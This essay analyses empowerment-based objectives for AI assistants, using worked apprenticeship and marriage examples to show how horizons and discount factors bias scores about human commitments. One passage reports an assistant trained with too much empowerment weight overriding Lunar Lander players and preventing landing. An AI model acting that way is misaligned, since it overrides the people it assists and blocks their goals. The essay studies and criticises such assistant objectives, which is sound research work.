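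Anthony also developed soft-horizon empowerment, partly because an ordinary horizon cuts off abruptly. It builds on what he calls strategic affinity, a way of grouping action sequences by how similar their possible future states are. He tried it on a gambling problem, a box-pushing puzzle and a game modelled on Pac-Man. The method ought to put the cabinetmaker and the boatbuilder in separate groups if the comparison extends to the years when their work differs. But the comparison still has to end at some point, and benefits that come later don't raise a commitment's score.

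### Estimating a person's options from random action

Empowerment can be estimated with less computation by simulating random behaviour. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues needed an estimate of human empowerment fast enough for an assistant to learn while a person was playing a game. They simulated several runs of random actions from the current state and used the variance of the end states as the score. They treated high variance as a sign that the person had a lot of control.

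This worked reasonably well in small tests. In one, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the corner of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When the assistant measured empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different end states, the person always reached the goal, in 5.24 steps on average. When it used the variance of the end states instead, the person succeeded in 99 per cent of trials and took 8.79 steps.

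Twenty volunteers then used an assistant to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The assistant's training included a bonus based on ten random runs from each state. The volunteers landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this assistant and 17 per cent of the time with one trained without the bonus.

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the player and keep the craft hovering, and it sometimes prevented landing altogether. They attributed this to an excessive preference for stability. The player can do nothing more after landing, so the failure is also consistent with a penalty on closing off options.

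Using variance for a human life would cause its own problems. It requires a numerical distance between end states, which is easy to define for a spacecraft's position but not for being a cabinetmaker or a nurse. Du and colleagues also note that their method assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. Because variance rises with luck, such an estimate could give a high score to someone whose future depended on a lottery.

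For commitments, however, the main problem is the random action itself. In a small example by Jung and colleagues, an agent with two actions starts in a state where each action has a different result, but one result is a trap that it can never leave. Its empowerment corresponds to two distinct outcomes at every horizon from one step to five. If the agent acts at random, the equivalent figure falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because random action gives all 32 five-step sequences equal weight and most of them end in the trap.

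An apprenticeship with free quitting has the same structure, since the apprentice can leave in any year but can never come back. Suppose that each year the apprentice picks at random among the nine available moves (staying, or leaving for one of the eight ordinary situations). The chance of staying for three years is then 1 in 729. At n = 4, random choices carry about 3.02 bits of information about the end state, hardly more than the 3 bits for declining, although the true score is 5.32. If the apprentice instead tossed a coin each month to decide whether to stay, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 69 billion, and a simulation of ten million such lives would probably not produce a single qualified cabinetmaker.

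Estimating empowerment from random actions also reverses the effect of the exit rule. If the contract forbids quitting, an apprentice who acts at random still qualifies, so the estimate rises from 3.02 bits to 5, while the true score falls from 5.32 to 5. An assistant that relied on this estimate would prefer the contract that forbids quitting.

### When no single horizon works

A fixed horizon has to be longer than the time the commitment takes to produce its benefits, but shorter than the time the person would need to reach every state whichever choice they made.

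This rule follows from how the measure works. The experiments in mazes, artificial networks, games and simulated control tasks confirm that a horizon can be too short or too long, but none of them involved a human commitment. Even the human volunteers in *AvE* were landing a simulated spacecraft. Nobody has found the upper or lower limit for marriage, apprenticeship or settling down by experiment.

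A modeller can look for the limits by computing the scores at every horizon, as in the apprenticeship table, and noting when the new outcomes first appear. The next step is to add a few pairs of situations that plainly differ, such as being in debt and having savings, and note when their scores become equal. If the penalty keeps the same sign between these two horizons, the exact choice of n matters little. Otherwise, the modeller should report the penalty at each horizon, because a single figure would hide the disagreement.

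There may be no horizon that suits two commitments of very different length. Suppose that anyone can retrain for any occupation within ten years, that training places never close, and that the description records only a person's present occupation. A four-year apprenticeship then needs a horizon of at least four years but less than ten, because from ten years onwards the person who signed and the person who declined can reach the same occupations and so have equal scores. Now suppose that the main benefit of a marriage is care in old age, which lets the couple keep living at home, and that this benefit is 30 years away. The marriage needs a horizon of at least 30 years, at which the apprenticeship makes no difference to the score. The conflict disappears only if one of the choices rules something out permanently, since the scores can then differ however long the horizon is.

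A modeller could use a different horizon for each commitment, but would then have to know beforehand how long each one takes to bring its benefits. Part of the appeal of empowerment was that it seemed to require so little detailed knowledge of marriage and work. The scores would also be hard to compare. More outcomes are usually within reach over 30 years than over four, so a 30-year score tends to be higher whatever it describes. Someone choosing between an apprenticeship in a distant town and a marriage at home could not simply take the option with the higher score. Schneider and colleagues avoid picking a single horizon by adding up the scores for many, with less weight on the longer ones.

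## Replacing the fixed horizon with a discount

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight at each further step into the future. It lets a modeller judge a commitment by every year, with less weight on later years, instead of by a single year.

In measures of this kind, Schneider and colleagues discount whole n-step scores, Myers and colleagues discount the effects of single actions, and Heitzig and Potham discount each goal by the time it takes to attain. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the one-time apprenticeship from the worked example, where the person who declines scores 3 bits at every horizon, while the person who signs scores nothing for three years and 5 bits from the fourth year onwards.

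### Adding up the scores for many horizons

Discounted empowerment, as Schneider and colleagues define it, is a weighted sum of n-step scores:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The discounted measure adds up the n-step scores for every n up to the length of an episode, which is one complete run of a simulation. It weights each score by λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is the discount factor. Schneider and colleagues introduced this measure to deal with long horizons at which every state has the same score. Scores at those horizons add the same amount to every state's total, so only the shorter horizons affect how the states compare.

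Suppose the sum for the apprenticeship runs over an endless future. The weights then add up to 1/(1 − λ), so multiplying the total by 1 − λ turns it into a weighted average in bits. Declining averages 3 bits whatever λ is. The horizons from the fourth year onwards have a combined weight of λ³, so signing averages 5λ³ bits. Signing scores higher when 5λ³ exceeds 3, that is, when λ exceeds about 0.84.

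Schneider and colleagues used λ = 0.95. With yearly steps, signing then averages 4.29 bits, because the three years of training carry only 14 per cent of the weight. The length of the sum still matters, because declining scores higher at this λ unless the sum covers at least nine years.

The discounted penalty for any commitment is the weighted average of its penalties at the separate horizons, so the choice of λ can change its sign only if those penalties differ in sign. The table applies an infinite sum with yearly steps to the earlier examples.

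| Commitment | Horizons with a penalty (years) | Values of λ at which committing scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship, no quitting, 32 situations open later | 1 to 3 | above 0.84 |
| The same, but quitting is possible and leaves 4 of the 8 ordinary situations | 1 to 3 | above 0.62 |
| The same, but quitting is free | none | all |
| No quitting, no work in the trade or return to ordinary life before year 7 | 1 to 6 | above 0.92 |
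| No quitting, only 6 situations open later | all | none |
| No quitting, but the person who declined can reach 40 situations from year 10 | 1 to 3, and from 10 | none |
| Marriage | 1 to 5 | above 0.77 |

The marriage needs a lower λ than the original apprenticeship, even though its benefits come two years later, because its early penalty is at most 0.68 bits, compared with 3 bits for the apprenticeship. A discounted sum accounts for both when the benefits arrive and how large they are relative to what the person gave up in the meantime, while a fixed horizon shows only whether they have arrived by a certain year.

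In the second-last row, signing scores higher at every horizon from four to nine years, but no discount factor favours it. Declining averages 3 + 2.32λ⁹ bits, which is always more than the 5λ³ bits for signing. The training years count most when λ is low, and the years after the tenth count most when it is high, by which time the person who declined has more options. A modeller who reported only the discounted score would miss the six years in which the apprentice was better placed.

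No single horizon suited both the apprenticeship, which matters only at horizons of four to nine years, and the marriage, which increases empowerment at horizons of 30 years or more. Discounting helps because both benefits affect the score. At λ = 0.95, each range carries about 23 per cent of the weight. But if the marriage reduced empowerment by one bit at every horizon up to 29 years, it would have to increase it by more than 3.4 bits at longer horizons to make up for this.

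### The length of a step

A discount factor applies to each step, so how quickly it discounts the future depends on how long a step lasts. At λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. That is 13.5 years if a step is a year, but just over one year if a step is a month.

Suppose a modeller scores the same apprenticeship in monthly steps and keeps λ at 0.95. The 32 situations become available at the end of the fourth year, which is now n = 48. The contract is unchanged, but signing now averages 5 × 0.95⁴⁷ bits, or 0.45, against 3 for declining. Even if the apprentice could enter the trade in the thirty-seventh month, signing would average only 0.79 bits.

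To avoid this, the modeller should choose a yearly discount first and then convert it to a monthly one. A discount of 0.95 a year becomes its twelfth root, about 0.9957 a month, and signing then averages 4.09 bits. This is slightly below the 4.29 bits for yearly steps because the monthly model also counts the first eleven months of the fourth year as months without choice.

Schneider and colleagues found that λ, unlike n, made hardly any difference to their results, so they kept it at 0.95 in all their experiments. In the apprenticeship example, λ changes which choice scores higher. Signing averages 2.56 bits at λ = 0.8, which is less than declining, and 3.65 bits at λ = 0.9, which is more.

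The difference probably comes from their gridworld, where agents could undo any step. A cell from which an agent can reach many others in three steps will often be well placed over ten steps too, so scores at different horizons are mostly similar and their weights matter little. The finding is therefore good evidence about navigation, but it gives no reason to think the choice of λ is unimportant for marriage or training, where the scores differ between horizons.

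An appendix to Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper suggests that the weight on a person's later power could reflect life expectancy. If the risk of death were the same every year, someone with another 50 years to live on average would have a yearly discount factor of 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. With that factor, signing has an average discounted empowerment of 4.71 bits. The break-even value of 0.84 corresponds to about 6.4 remaining years, so the score would be higher for the apprenticeship for most young people, but not for someone expected to live another five years. This is only an approximation because real death rates rise with age, but it gives λ the same meaning whether steps are months or years.

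### Discounting the effects of single choices

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues discount twice. They start with one human action Aₜ, taken at step t, and ask how much information it carries about a later state S⁺. They draw the delay before that later state at random. A delay of one step has probability 1 − γ, and each further step is γ times as likely as the one before, which gives an average delay of ten steps at γ = 0.9. They then add up this influence over the person's successive actions, using the same γ again:

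E = the expected value of I(A₀; S⁺ | s₀) + γ I(A₁; S⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺ | s₂) + …

Under the second discount, an assistant should help the person reach states where their actions will have influence later as well as now.

This measure can be estimated without listing every possible action sequence, which the sum of n-step scores requires. Myers and colleagues train neural networks on records of gameplay. One network predicts later states from the current situation and the human's action, and another predicts them from the situation alone. The difference between their predictions estimates the action's influence. In one cramped kitchen of the cooking game, with simulated human players, the resulting assistant scored 91 points on average, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random.

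Applying the double discount to the apprenticeship requires an assumption about behaviour, because the measure depends on what people tend to do. If people choose each year with equal probability among the situations open to them, and γ is 0.9, then declining scores 0.04 bits and signing scores 0.09, after multiplying by 1 − γ as before. Signing scores higher than declining if γ exceeds about 0.75.

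These scores are low because most choices in the example have no lasting effect. The person who declined may live in one town this year and another the next, and the randomly drawn delay ends after the next move nine times in ten. An observer who knew the delay would learn 3 bits about this year's choice in the one case in ten when the observation comes straight away and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.3 bits. Without knowing the delay, the observer can't tell whether the state reflects this year's choice or a later one, so the average falls to 0.04 bits.

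Raising γ therefore gives more weight to the years after the apprentice has qualified, but it also delays the observation, which makes easily reversed choices harder to detect. At γ = 0.99, one year's choice by the person who declined carries about 0.0005 bits, which is another form of the flat landscape. A choice with permanent effects, such as entering a trade for life, would keep its influence however long the delay.

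Myers and colleagues set the discount on an assistant's own future rewards to zero, so that it learned to pursue only the person's immediate influence. It did far worse than their standard assistant, which used 0.9. This supports looking beyond the present step, but it does not show that 0.9 gives a long enough horizon for a commitment. At γ = 0.9, 73 per cent of the weight falls on the fourth year and later if steps are yearly, but only 0.7 per cent falls on horizons of 48 months and more if steps are monthly.

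Myers and colleagues are aware that a discount leaves the problem of commitments open. They prove a link between empowerment and reward when the discount factor γ is close to 1, but they also write that perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that it can conflict with people's own goals. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, and Myers and colleagues do not want an assistant to hinder the decision for that reason.

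### Assistants built on language models

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant that suggests code, but they replace the horizon and discount with a threshold. They cut off human-written programs at random points and use a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation was. They then train the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above 2^(−η), where they choose η. With η = 1, for example, the suggestion would stop before its total probability fell below one half.

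The assistant therefore writes what is predictable and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The method looks ahead to the next decision, however many words away that is. This works for code because an assistant can quickly write a routine passage and then hand over control. No assistant can serve the routine years of an apprenticeship for someone, so the threshold can't be used to weigh those years against what follows.

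*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) concerns the influence of artificial agents rather than that of their users. For each state an agent meets while acting, it measures the information that the agent's actions carry, then averages across those states. A high score indicates a capable agent, which may or may not leave its user with more options.

Some evidence from real use suggests that users' immediate approval is a poor guide to how an assistant affects them in the long run. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, looking for those that risked giving users a distorted picture of reality or leading them to judgements and actions that were not truly their own. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. The result does not help with choosing a discount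 factor, because the paper is about people's judgement rather than how many outcomes they could reach.

### Discounting each goal by the time it takes

Goal-attainment power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states in which the person would count it as attained. The person's capability for a goal g in state s is

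C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ_h times the expected capability in the next state

If the world ends without the goal being attained, the capability is zero. A goal that the person is certain to attain in four years therefore has capability γ_h⁴. The person's power combines the capabilities for all goals:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all goals g

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes the measure favour reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit at any ζ. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can attain each of four goals with probability one half. At ζ = 2 this gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry, since a person who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits and a person who faces k equally likely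 outcomes with no control has −log₂ k.

In the apprenticeship example, each situation counts as a separate goal. The person who declines is already in one of the 8 ordinary situations and can enter any of the other 7 within a year, so the sum for declining is 1 + 7γ_h². The person who signs passes through four stages (newly signed, and one, two and three years into training) before the 32 situations become reachable in the fourth year, so the sum for signing is 1 + γ_h² + γ_h⁴ + γ_h⁶ + 32γ_h⁸.

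At γ_h = 0.9, signing scores 4.07 bits and declining scores 2.74, but at γ_h = 0.7, signing scores 1.88 and declining scores 2.15. The two scores are equal when γ_h is about 0.74.

These illustrative figures do not follow the 2026 paper in every respect. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world without cycles, in which nobody can return to an earlier state, whereas the person who declined can move back and forth between towns. A modeller could remove the cycles by adding the year to each state. Each situation would then count as a separate goal in each year, which would raise all the scores. Over 40 years, signing would score 6.24 bits and declining 5.13 at γ_h = 0.9, while at γ_h = 0.7 declining would score 3.12 and signing 2.45. Adding the year therefore doesn't change which choice scores higher at either value of γ_h.

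The exponent ζ is meant to reward reliability, but it also affects patience. Raising γ_h⁴ to the power of 2 gives γ_h⁸, so the discount applies twice. If ζ were 1, a value that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, signing would have the higher score from a γ_h of about 0.54 instead of 0.74. At ζ = 3, it would need a γ_h of about 0.82. A modeller who raises ζ to discourage gambling will therefore also make the measure less favourable to slow commitments.

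The measure also counts each of the four stages of training as an attained goal, although the apprentice cannot avoid any of them. Without the three later stages, signing would score 3.89 bits at γ_h = 0.9 and 1.51 at γ_h = 0.7, and neither ranking would change. A monthly model would have 48 stages, and with little discounting they would add a lot to the score of someone with no choices. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the result can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. For a commitment, the list of goals should leave out differences that only mark the passage of time.

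The discount also lowers the score for maintaining something more than the score for reaching it. In the version by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the discount depends on the earliest moment at which the person is sure to have satisfied the goal. Someone who wants to live in another town satisfies that goal on the day they arrive, while someone who wants to stay married for 30 years satisfies theirs only after 30 years. If the move takes one year and γ_h = 0.9, the capability is 0.9 for the move and 0.04 for the marriage. Squaring these gives 0.81 and less than 0.002, so a lasting marriage would add almost nothing to a person's power, even if they were certain to achieve it.

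Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their examples by setting γ_h to 1, which they can do because they consider only a fixed number of steps. The capability is then the probability of reaching the goal within those steps. But the number of steps is itself a fixed horizon, so it would again decide whether signing or declining scored higher.

The value of γ_h also affects how an assistant handles an irreversible decision. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who wants an assistant to carry out one of two irreversible actions and sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. Each request for confirmation delays the goal by one step but catches some errors. With a 10 per cent error rate and γ_h = 0.99, the assistant does best to ask once before acting. By the same formula, it would act without asking if γ_h were below about 0.94. An assistant that discounts steeply would thus help someone sign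 a binding contract without checking whether they had chosen it by mistake, although the same discount gives the contract a low score.

### Delay invariance

Heitzig and Potham require that a uniform delay not change which of two situations ranks higher, a property they call delay invariance. If every goal takes one year longer to attain, every capability is multiplied by γ_h, and taking the logarithm turns this into subtracting a constant, ζ log₂(1/γ_h). At ζ = 2, the constant is 0.30 bits when γ_h is 0.9 and 1.03 bits when it is 0.7. Both situations lose the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Heitzig and Potham argue that this requirement discourages an assistant from disempowering people in the distant future as well as the near future.

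Delay invariance applies only if all goals are delayed equally, so it doesn't protect commitments from the discount. If the choice between signing and declining lay ten years ahead, both scores would fall by the same number of bits and the ranking would stay the same. But signing today delays only some goals. The apprentice waits four years for the 32 situations, while the person who declined waits at most one year for the 8 ordinary ones.

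Leaving aside the situation each person is already in, the apprentice gains 2 bits by having four times as many situations but loses some bits by waiting three extra years. The loss is 0.91 bits at γ_h = 0.9, so signing is worthwhile. At γ_h = 0.7 the loss is 3.09 bits, which is more than the gain.

A modeller could make the delays equal by defining all goals for the same date. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, mentions goals that concern the state of the world at one particular time. If every goal described the person's situation in the tenth year, the discount would affect all of them equally, and signing would lead by 2 bits whatever γ_h was. But that would bring back the fixed horizon, because the choice of year would decide the result.

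### Aversion to uneven power over time

A person's power in one year is only part of what Heitzig and Potham want an assistant to consider. They also combine the values for successive years, using a second discount factor, γ_r, for later power. A plain sum would treat a year with 1 bit and a year with 5 bits as equal to two years with 3 bits each. Heitzig and Potham reject this because they do not want an assistant to buy high power at one time with very low power at another. In the 2026 paper, long-term power for one person in a world without chance can be written as

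L = −log₂(2^(−ηP₀) + γ_r 2^(−ηP₁) + γ_r² 2^(−ηP₂) + …)

Here P₀, P₁ and so on are the person's power in successive years, and η > 0 sets how strongly the measure penalizes unevenness between years. Each year adds an amount that grows quickly as power falls, so a few years with little power can outweigh many years with a lot of it.

Suppose a commitment gives a person 1 bit of power in each of the first three years and 5 bits in every later year, while declining gives 3 bits every year. Let γ_r be so close to 1 that the discount hardly matters. With a plain sum, the commitment scores higher once the horizon exceeds 6 years. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, the horizon must exceed 15 years if η = 1, and 51 years, longer than most working lives, if η = 2.

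The result depends heavily on how little power the person has at the start. If the first three years gave 0 bits instead of 1, a plain sum would favour the commitment from the eighth year, but the formula with η = 1 would favour it only after more than 31 years. The 2025 version requires η to be greater than 1, so the wait would be even longer.

A discount on later power adds to this effect. Over an endless future, a plain sum favours the commitment with 1 bit in the early years if γ_r exceeds 0.79. This threshold rises to 0.93 with η = 1 and to 0.98 with η = 2. A low γ_r expresses the objection that the benefits come too late, while a high η expresses the objection that the early years are too restricted, whatever comes later. Someone could reasonably hold either objection without the other.

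In the complete measure, the early years need not score so low, because each year's power already includes goals that the person will attain later. At γ_h = 0.7, the apprentice has 1.88 bits on signing, 2.46 after one year, 3.20 after two and 4.06 after three. The person who declined has 2.15 throughout, so the apprentice is behind only at the start. With η = 1 and γ_r close to 1, signing scores higher once the formula covers three years, even though declining gives more power on the day of signing.

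## Comparing committing now with staying free to commit later

In the apprenticeship examples so far, anyone who declined permanently lost the chance to sign. Many offers stay open longer. A workshop that takes on apprentices every autumn will probably do so next autumn too, and an engaged couple can wait and marry next year. When the offer stays open, the score for declining also includes the outcomes of committing later.

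### Why waiting includes most of what committing leads to

Suppose that signing takes one step and that the master is certain to accept. Someone who is still free can use the first step to sign, and can then follow any plan open to a person who had already signed. Whatever the committed person can reach in n steps, the free person can therefore reach in n + 1:

Eₙ₊₁(free) ≥ Eₙ(committed)

This also holds when chance plays a part, because the free person has all of the committed person's plans and others besides.

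The inequality compares the two people at different horizons, but the penalty compares them at the same horizon, so the free person has one year less to use the commitment. This matters only while the committed person's list of outcomes is still changing. Once another year adds nothing to that list, the free person's list contains all of it, and committing can no longer score higher. Before then, the committed person's score at horizon n can exceed the free person's by at most the amount that the free person's own score rises between n and n + 1.

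In this version of the original contract, the master repeats the offer every year. The apprentice still cannot quit and can enter any of 32 situations from the fourth year. The description records how far the training has got. After one year, the person who waited can be in any of the 8 ordinary situations or newly signed. Each of the next three years adds one more stage of training to these possibilities, and someone who signed in the first year can have qualified by the fifth.

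| Horizon (years) | Situations after signing | Bits | Situations after waiting | Bits | Penalty for signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 9 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 11 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 32 | 5.00 | 12 | 3.58 | −1.42 |
| 5 onwards | 32 | 5.00 | 44 | 5.46 | 0.46 |

When the offer can be taken up later, signing now leads only at a horizon of four years. When the offer came only once, signing led by 2 bits at every horizon of four years or more. A modeller who lengthened the horizon from three years to four would conclude that the penalty for signing had gone, but it would return at five.

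No value of the discount factor λ puts signing ahead in the weighted sum over all horizons. Signing leads by 1.42 bits in the fourth year, but it trails by 3.46 bits in the third, which also carries more weight. For the one-time offer, any λ above 0.84 put signing ahead.

### Postponing for ever

A person who follows the five-year score will wait. A year later they have the same 8 situations and the same offer, so the scores are the same and they wait again. Of the 44 situations counted in the score for waiting, 36 require signing at some point, but a person who always follows the score never signs. After forty years, their score would have included the trade forty times, though they never learned it.

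The arithmetic behind the advice is correct each year, since waiting leaves 12 more situations within reach than signing. But the score counts what the person could still do, without accounting for what they will do next year if they follow the rule.

An assistant that chooses partly at random would eventually get out of this loop. Heitzig and Potham have their assistant pick each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where a higher β makes it follow the score more strictly. Applied to the five-year scores with β = 5, the value they used in a gridworld experiment, this rule would give signing a probability of about 17 per cent each year. The person would sign after six years on average, but only by luck. Given forty years, the same rule would also have about a 15 per cent chance of signing the worse contract, which opens only 6 situations and forbids quitting.

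Letting the apprentice quit at any step for any of the 8 ordinary situations, and sign again later, removes the problem more cleanly. Signing and waiting then make the same number of situations reachable at every horizon except four years, where signing makes 43 reachable and waiting makes 12, a difference of 1.84 bits. Signing therefore scores higher at every discount factor. So for the apprenticeship, endless postponement happens only if the offer stays open and there is a barrier to leaving.

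### Offers that lapse, and lives that end

Even if the person knows when the offer ends, waiting scores higher than signing at long horizons until the last chance arrives. Suppose the last chance is next year. At horizons of five years or more, someone who waits can reach 40 situations, which gives 5.32 bits, compared with 5 for signing now. In the final year the choice is the same as the one-time offer and signing scores 2 bits higher, so someone who follows the score signs only then.

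Waiting can score lower than signing now if the place might be gone by next year. Suppose next year is the last chance to sign, and a person who loses the place falls back on an ordinary situation they chose beforehand. At horizons of five years or more, waiting scores 5.09 bits if the risk of losing the place is 5 per cent, but 4.92 bits, which is less than signing, if the risk is 10 per cent. The two options score the same at a risk of about 7.5 per cent, so even a fairly reliable offer can be worth taking at once.

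Age may reduce the commitment's benefits without ruling it out. If starting a year late opened fewer than 32 qualified situations, signing now would score higher only if the loss exceeded 12, because the person who waits also keeps the 8 ordinary situations and the 4 stages of training. Waiting would still score higher for someone who expects a late start to remove two or three situations.

Even though nobody can postpone for ever, the measure can still favour waiting until it is almost too late to benefit. Consider a person of 25 who will retire at 65 and uses a horizon that ends on that date. Waiting scores higher while five or more years remain, and signing scores higher at 61, when four remain. The person would therefore sign at 61 and qualify only on reaching retirement, because an n-step score does not count how long anyone enjoys an outcome. Replacing the single horizon with a discounted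 sum over the remaining years does not help, because the person would then never sign.

### Relationships that keep growing

An apprenticeship delivers its benefits all at once, so starting a year late makes no difference in the long run. Marriage may be different. Suppose a couple can reach one shared outcome on the day they marry, and the number of outcomes doubles with every year together. Suppose also that couples who have been together longer can reach everything open to couples who married more recently. Nobody who marries can return to the 8 ordinary situations.

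Someone who marries now can reach 2ⁿ outcomes after n years. Someone who waits can reach the 8 ordinary situations plus the 2ⁿ⁻¹ outcomes of marrying a year later, which include those of marrying any later than that. Both can reach 16 outcomes at four years. At five years, marrying now gives 32 outcomes and waiting gives 24, and the difference in empowerment approaches 1 bit as the horizon lengthens. In the discounted sum, marrying now scores higher if λ is above about 0.87.

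This is the one case so far in which a standing offer fits the claim that only short horizons penalise commitment. The result depends on the growth rate, because a person who waits a year gives up a year's growth. If shared outcomes grew by 10 per cent a year from the same start, marrying now would take until the forty-seventh year to score higher than waiting, and its lead would never exceed 0.14 bits. If growth stopped, the inclusion argument would apply and waiting would score at least as high from then on.

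The result also depends on whether the description records how long the couple have been married. If it does, the outcomes of a four-year marriage no longer count among those of a five-year marriage. Someone who waits could marry in any of the n years, and the outcomes of all those possible marriages add up to 2ⁿ − 1. Adding the 8 ordinary situations gives 2ⁿ + 7, compared with 2ⁿ for someone who marries now. Waiting therefore scores higher at every horizon, though only by 0.29 bits at five years and 0.01 at ten.

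A modeller has good reason to add the length of a relationship to the state if people value a long marriage as such. But if length matters only because trust lets a couple do more, the doubling already accounts for it. Recording the years as well would then give the person who waits credit for many marriages that differ little except in their starting date.

### What economists mean by the value of waiting

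Economists have also found value in waiting when a step is irreversible but can be put off. An early example is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers the preservation of natural areas. A wild valley left alone can still be built on later, but building on it is irreversible. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences of development would arrive over time whether or not anyone built. A planner who recognises this has a stronger reason to postpone.

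The OECD describes quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing, as the value of the information gained by delaying. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting can score higher on empowerment even when nothing is uncertain and the person learns nothing, as in the standing-offer example.

Suppose, using invented figures, that training is worth 100 to an apprentice if the trade prospers and −60 if it declines, that each is equally likely, and that a year's delay reduces the value of whatever follows by 10 per cent. Signing now is worth 20 on average. If the apprentice will know no more next year, waiting is worth 18, so they should sign now. If they will know by then whether the trade will prosper, they can sign only if it will. Waiting is then worth half of 90, or 45, so they should wait. The five-year empowerment score is 0.46 bits higher for waiting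 in both cases, unless the modeller adds what the apprentice learns to the description.

A project can be worth delaying even when its benefits exceed its cost. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) studied an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate at random. They found that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of being able to wait. Under reasonable assumptions about the fluctuations, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

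That supports the intuition behind empowerment, because it can be sensible to turn down a commitment that looks worthwhile today. But delay can have drawbacks, such as lost income or the risk that a competitor gets there first, so the investor should go ahead once the benefits are high enough. An empowerment score doesn't count the income lost while waiting, so it gives no threshold at which to stop. The published version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) applies the same analysis to scrapping a project. By analogy, someone in an unhappy marriage may have a reason to delay an irreversible divorce that resembles an unmarried person's reason to delay the wedding.

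Committing can also create options. *Real Options*, a primer on applying financial option theory to business decisions, lists both the option to defer and staged investment. A company with a lease on land can wait to build until prices justify it. A pharmaceutical company, by contrast, spends money on research in stages and can abandon the project midway if the news is bad. Each stage is an option on the value of later stages, so the company gets its later options by starting.

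An apprenticeship resembles the lease if the main uncertainty is about the trade, since a person can watch the furniture market from outside. It resembles the research project if the main uncertainty is whether the person is any good at joinery. Suppose success and failure are worth the same as before, but only a first year in the workshop reveals which it will be, and an unsuited apprentice can then leave with a loss of 20. Signing now is worth 40 on average, and waiting a year to sign is worth 36. Starting at once is therefore better if the person can find out only by trying and is free to leave afterwards.

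When exit is free, the empowerment score and economic theory both favour signing. They conflict over binding contracts, because in economic theory the choice depends on what the person will learn or earn during the delay, while the n-step count depends only on what remains possible.

### Simulated agents that put off choosing

An agent can be designed to weigh a goal as well as its options. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani compute channel capacity using only mixtures of action sequences that achieve a required average reward. A parameter µ sets how much the reward matters. At µ = 0 the agent only maximises empowerment, and at high values it takes the best route to its goal. In a small gridworld, average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits for an agent with no goal and fell towards zero as the agent became fully committed to one.

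In one experiment, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few moves, and the route around it was much longer. The agent lost one point for every step away from the goal, and it could choose to stand still. At µ = 0.03, it stopped at the mouth of the tunnel without committing to either route. At µ = 0.04, it went one cell into the tunnel and stopped. At µ = 0.17, it went through to the goal.

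The agent at the mouth of the tunnel behaves much like the person who always means to sign next year, although the agent loses something by waiting. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that such an agent is well placed if its goal might change. They tested a related idea by comparing an agent that took the best route to a goal with one that took a longer route with more freedom of movement. After five to eight steps, they moved the goal to a random cell. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent with more freedom of movement reached the new goal at no greater cost than the other, and perhaps at a slightly lower one.

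This is weak support for keeping options open. The researchers counted losses only from the moment the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out what the agent had already lost on the longer route. Even though this omission favored keeping options open, and the new goal could be anywhere, the benefit was slight at best.

In another experiment, the agent had to choose between two goals, and delaying the choice did no harm. Some cells on the way to the first goal carried an extra penalty, while those on the way to the second made the agent more likely to slip. The agent went to the first goal with µ at 6.7 and to the second with µ at 10.2. In both cases it started along the same central corridor, from which it could still reach either goal, and turned off only where it had to choose. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe this as delaying commitment for as long as the reward requirement allows.

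The two kinds of delay deserve different judgements. The agent in the corridor was getting closer to both goals while it put off the choice, like a student taking courses that count towards two professions, but the agent at the tunnel was making no progress towards any goal. An n-step score does not distinguish between them unless the modeller adds a reward for progress, which requires knowing something about what the person wants.

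### Asking for confirmation, and then obeying

Goal-attainment power limits delay in another way, since a goal counts for nothing if the person will never reach it. In the earlier example of the assistant that asks for confirmation, the person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant binds itself beforehand to act once it has heard the same answer k times in a row, which means the original order and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers differ, the person starts again. Heitzig and Potham derive the person's capability for either goal:

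C = γ_h^k p / (1 − γ_h^k q)

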